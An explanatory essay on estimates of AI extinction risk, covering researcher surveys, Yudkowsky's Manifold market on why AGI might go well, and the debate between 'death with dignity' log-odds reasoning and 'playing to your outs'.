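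The assumption about policy makes the biggest difference. Suppose someone agrees with MIRI that extinction is 90% likely if governments don't act, but thinks they are 89% likely to act and that this would remove the danger entirely. Her estimate of the overall risk is 0.11 × 90%, or about 10%. She could agree with MIRI's figure and still give the same answer as Hinton. MIRI is far less hopeful about governments, but its 90% doesn't include that judgment. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk similarly fall steeply as political will rises.

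In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. If things carried on as usual, they gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If people adopted pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the centralization of power. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also disagreed about policy, and some members expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

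Who answers also matters. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. People at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Some skeptics are missing too. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the previous survey because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Irving's estimate comes from a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and called that absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, as Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,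 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes.

Even careful respondents give unstable answers to questions like these. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042. They gave the automation of every occupation a 50% chance by 2098. The two questions sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are 56 years apart. Hinton said of his own figure, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Kauk put the AI Impacts question about extinction to 241 language models and also got about 10%, but this isn't independent support, because the models have probably learned from the published polls.

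The change in the median answer between surveys is more informative than its level. The median answer to the AI Impacts question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, before any of the incidents of 2026. People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on a number. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

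### Betting on why things might go well

Yudkowsky has asked people to bet on what the reason will be if AGI turns out okay. His market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, is on Manifold, a site where users trade with play money. It has fifteen explanations, labeled A to O, and an option for something wonderful that isn't on the list. The price of each is roughly the probability that traders give it, assuming things do turn out okay. These were the leading explanations in February 2026, when the market had 593 traders, and at an earlier point, when it had 559.

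| Explanation | Earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Something simple works, such as training an AI on human data and then training it to be kind (J) | 17% | 19% |
| Progress is gradual enough for earlier discoveries to keep each next step safe (I) | 8% | 18% |
| Something wonderful that isn't on the list | 8% | 16% |
| Alignment is easier than Yudkowsky thinks, and the leading developers have time to do it (C) | 15% | 9% |
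| AI does the alignment research (M) | 13% | 9% |
| Humanity delays AI and makes a tremendous effort on alignment (B) | 5% | 6% |
| A new kind of AI, much easier to align, overtakes today's (K) | 9% | 6% |
| Early AI makes people saner and better at coordinating (O) | 5% | 5% |
| The world holds off AGI until people have enhanced human intelligence or found a similar way out (A) | 7% | 3% |

In February, the traders gave a total of 55% to explanations J, I, C and M, which don't require anyone to delay AI on purpose, and 9% to B and A, which do. So they mostly expected that if things went well, the pessimists would turn out to have overestimated the difficulty.

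But the prices are not very reliable. Option I more than doubled between the two dates. Option D, in which early AGIs work honestly with people because they can't align their own successors either, fell on Manifold from 11% at one point to 1.3% by February. One trader reported single-handedly pushing another option from 1% to 8%. In a companion Manifold market where users supplied the answers, the second-highest answer, at 14%, was "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz", which refers to a user of the site.

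The market doesn't measure how likely survival is. Explanation J would be priced at 19% whether the chance that things turn out okay is 2% or 80%, though it would account for 0.4 percentage points of that chance in the first case and 15 in the second. Yudkowsky also warns on the page that a long list of ways to succeed makes success sound more likely than it is, because nobody has listed all the ways to fail beside it.

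His definition of "okay" is also demanding. People alive now must escape death and other awful fates, and the future must achieve at least 20% of the value it could have had. In the discussion *Arguably the most important topic*, he called that threshold "arbitrary and personal". A critic replied that a flourishing human civilization spread over hundreds of galaxies could count as a failure under it.

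A market on survival itself wouldn't be much better. Suppose a share pays $1 if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks extinction is 90% likely still has reason to buy at 80 cents, because she gains 20 cents if humanity survives and has no use for the money if it doesn't. Other traders can reason the same way, so the price would rise toward $1 whatever they believed. As one of Yudkowsky's traders put it, "you can't collect if you're dead". This distorts prices less in his market, because extinction wipes out bets on every explanation equally. Still, his traders have little reason to correct a silly price, because they are waiting for play money that they may not receive for decades, and then only after everyone agrees on why things went well.

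### Counting progress in log odds

Someone who thinks survival is very unlikely has a practical problem: almost nothing she does will make a visible difference. In his "death with dignity" post of April 2022, Yudkowsky offered a way to stay motivated even though doubling humanity's chances would, he thought, only take them "from 0% to 0%". He suggested judging actions by how much dignity they add, and he defined dignity as an increase in the log odds of survival. (He posted this on April 1 and played on the date at the end, but he has used the same language at other times.)

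If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are

log₂(p / (1 − p)).

Doubling the odds always adds 1 to this number, or one bit. At a probability of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. Doubling them gives 2 to 99, a probability of 2/101, or just under 2%. At 50%, the odds are 1 to 1, and doubling them gives 2 to 1, or about 67%.

| Chance of survival before | After the odds double | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
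|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 1 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 1 |

By this measure, work on the flat bottom of the S-shaped success curve still counts as progress, although it barely raises the probability of success. Such work could be a useful interpretability result or a company's decision to stop and investigate a warning. Enough of these contributions could eventually bring the world to the steep part of the curve, though Yudkowsky told his readers not to count on it.

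The rule doesn't change which of two certain improvements someone should choose, because the one that adds more bits also adds more probability. But it is a poor guide to how much to sacrifice, because one bit adds about 17 times as much probability at 50% as at 1%. A person deciding whether to give up her savings or her health should therefore look at the probability. Yudkowsky did this himself. He worked hardest, to the point of burning out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, and eased off when he came to think it was much lower.

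### Playing to outs

In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), a writer who posts as landfish accepts Yudkowsky's goal but finds his slogan depressing. "Dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill people who choose to end their lives, so it doesn't suggest trying to win. Landfish prefers an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. An out is an unlikely event that would still let a losing player win. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one of two cards from the 40 left in her deck. She should set up her other cards so that either of those two would win the game, even though she has only a 5% chance of drawing one. Playing to limit her losses would be pointless, because she loses in every other case.

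Landfish thinks most of the work would be looking for outs (alignment methods that might succeed, exceptionally able researchers, or policies that would allow more time and make the race less intense) rather than picking one clever scheme and hoping it works. People can also work on one necessary part of a plan while the rest looks doubtful. For example, if a plan needs three independent things to go right and each has a 10% chance, the plan has a 0.1% chance. Raising one of the three to 20% doubles the plan's chance, which adds almost exactly one bit of log odds. Landfish therefore regards the two slogans as different attitudes to the same strategy.

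Many commenters on the post were unconvinced. They pointed out that a card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all of humanity's outs, so someone who concentrates on the one she can see may ruin others without noticing. For example, if a known out offers a 2% chance of survival and all the unknown ones together offer 5%, an aggressive campaign that doubles the first and halves the second lowers the total from 7% to 6.5%. The campaigner would still see it as a great success. Landfish admitted not knowing of any outs either, but replied that increasing "dignity" requires finding them just as much, and that in most futures where humanity wins, somebody will have found one and planned for it.

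Another objection is that people will plan for whatever is comfortable. Yudkowsky had already warned that people meet an unwelcome fact, decide that they are doomed if it is true, and so assume that it is false, then do the same with the next one. If three such assumptions are independent and each has a 20% chance of being right, a person who makes them all is planning for less than 1% of the possible futures. Yudkowsky thought a person could justifiably make such an assumption only once, if ever. Landfish agreed that the danger was real and tried to separate comfortable assumptions from things that have to work for humanity to survive. The distinction is sensible, but a person who is thinking wishfully will usually believe that her assumption is a necessary one.

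The most serious worry is that desperate people will do harm. Landfish replied that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and that the people drawn to them tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. But the cult's badly executed attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 still killed more than a dozen people. One commenter noted that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment, so a slogan could help most of its readers and still do harm overall if it pushed a few toward destructive acts. Landfish thought the greater danger was that people would stop trying to make good plans, and mentioned a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation after hearing that every plan would fail.

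An invented example shows why a gamble can look attractive when the odds are low. Humanity's chance of survival is 1%. A cautious plan is certain to raise it to 2%. A bold plan has a 10% chance of raising it to 50%, but otherwise lowers it to 0.5%.

| Plan | Average chance of survival | Average change in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.0% | +1 |
| Bold | 5.5% | −0.2 |

If these numbers were right, anyone who wanted humanity to survive should choose the bold plan, and averaging the bits would give the wrong answer. Yudkowsky objects that such numbers are never right. He thinks that in a field this new and unforgiving, a plan that seems 40% likely to work has practically no chance, and that most wild schemes also take people and money away from sounder work. If the bold plan's odds were 1% instead of 10%, it would leave the average chance of survival at about 1%, no better than doing nothing.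 Averaging in bits is a crude safeguard against people who overrate their own schemes, but it seems reasonable for anyone who can't test their estimates.

Yudkowsky also rejected lying and other unethical acts, even for the sake of survival. He argued that no such act would save the world, and that if an unexpected hope appeared, people would have to coordinate quickly, which they couldn't do with anyone who had deceived them. Landfish agreed on this point but resented having to spell it out.

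A further objection is that even a real out may not be worth pursuing. In a card game, only winning matters, so any chance is worth taking. One commenter pointed out that outside the game, a drastic measure may be worth a lot of pain if it improves the odds by 2%, but not if it improves them by 0.02%. Another doubted that the approach would work for a large group, since a hundred people pursuing a hundred different outs would often interfere with one another.

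The two attitudes can be useful at different times. One commenter had needed a period of mourning to face the situation honestly, but thought many people would do better daily work if they were looking for outs. Both attitudes suit people who think they are losing. A researcher who puts the risk at 10%, like the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey, thinks humanity is well ahead, and a good player who is well ahead looks mainly for ways she could still lose.
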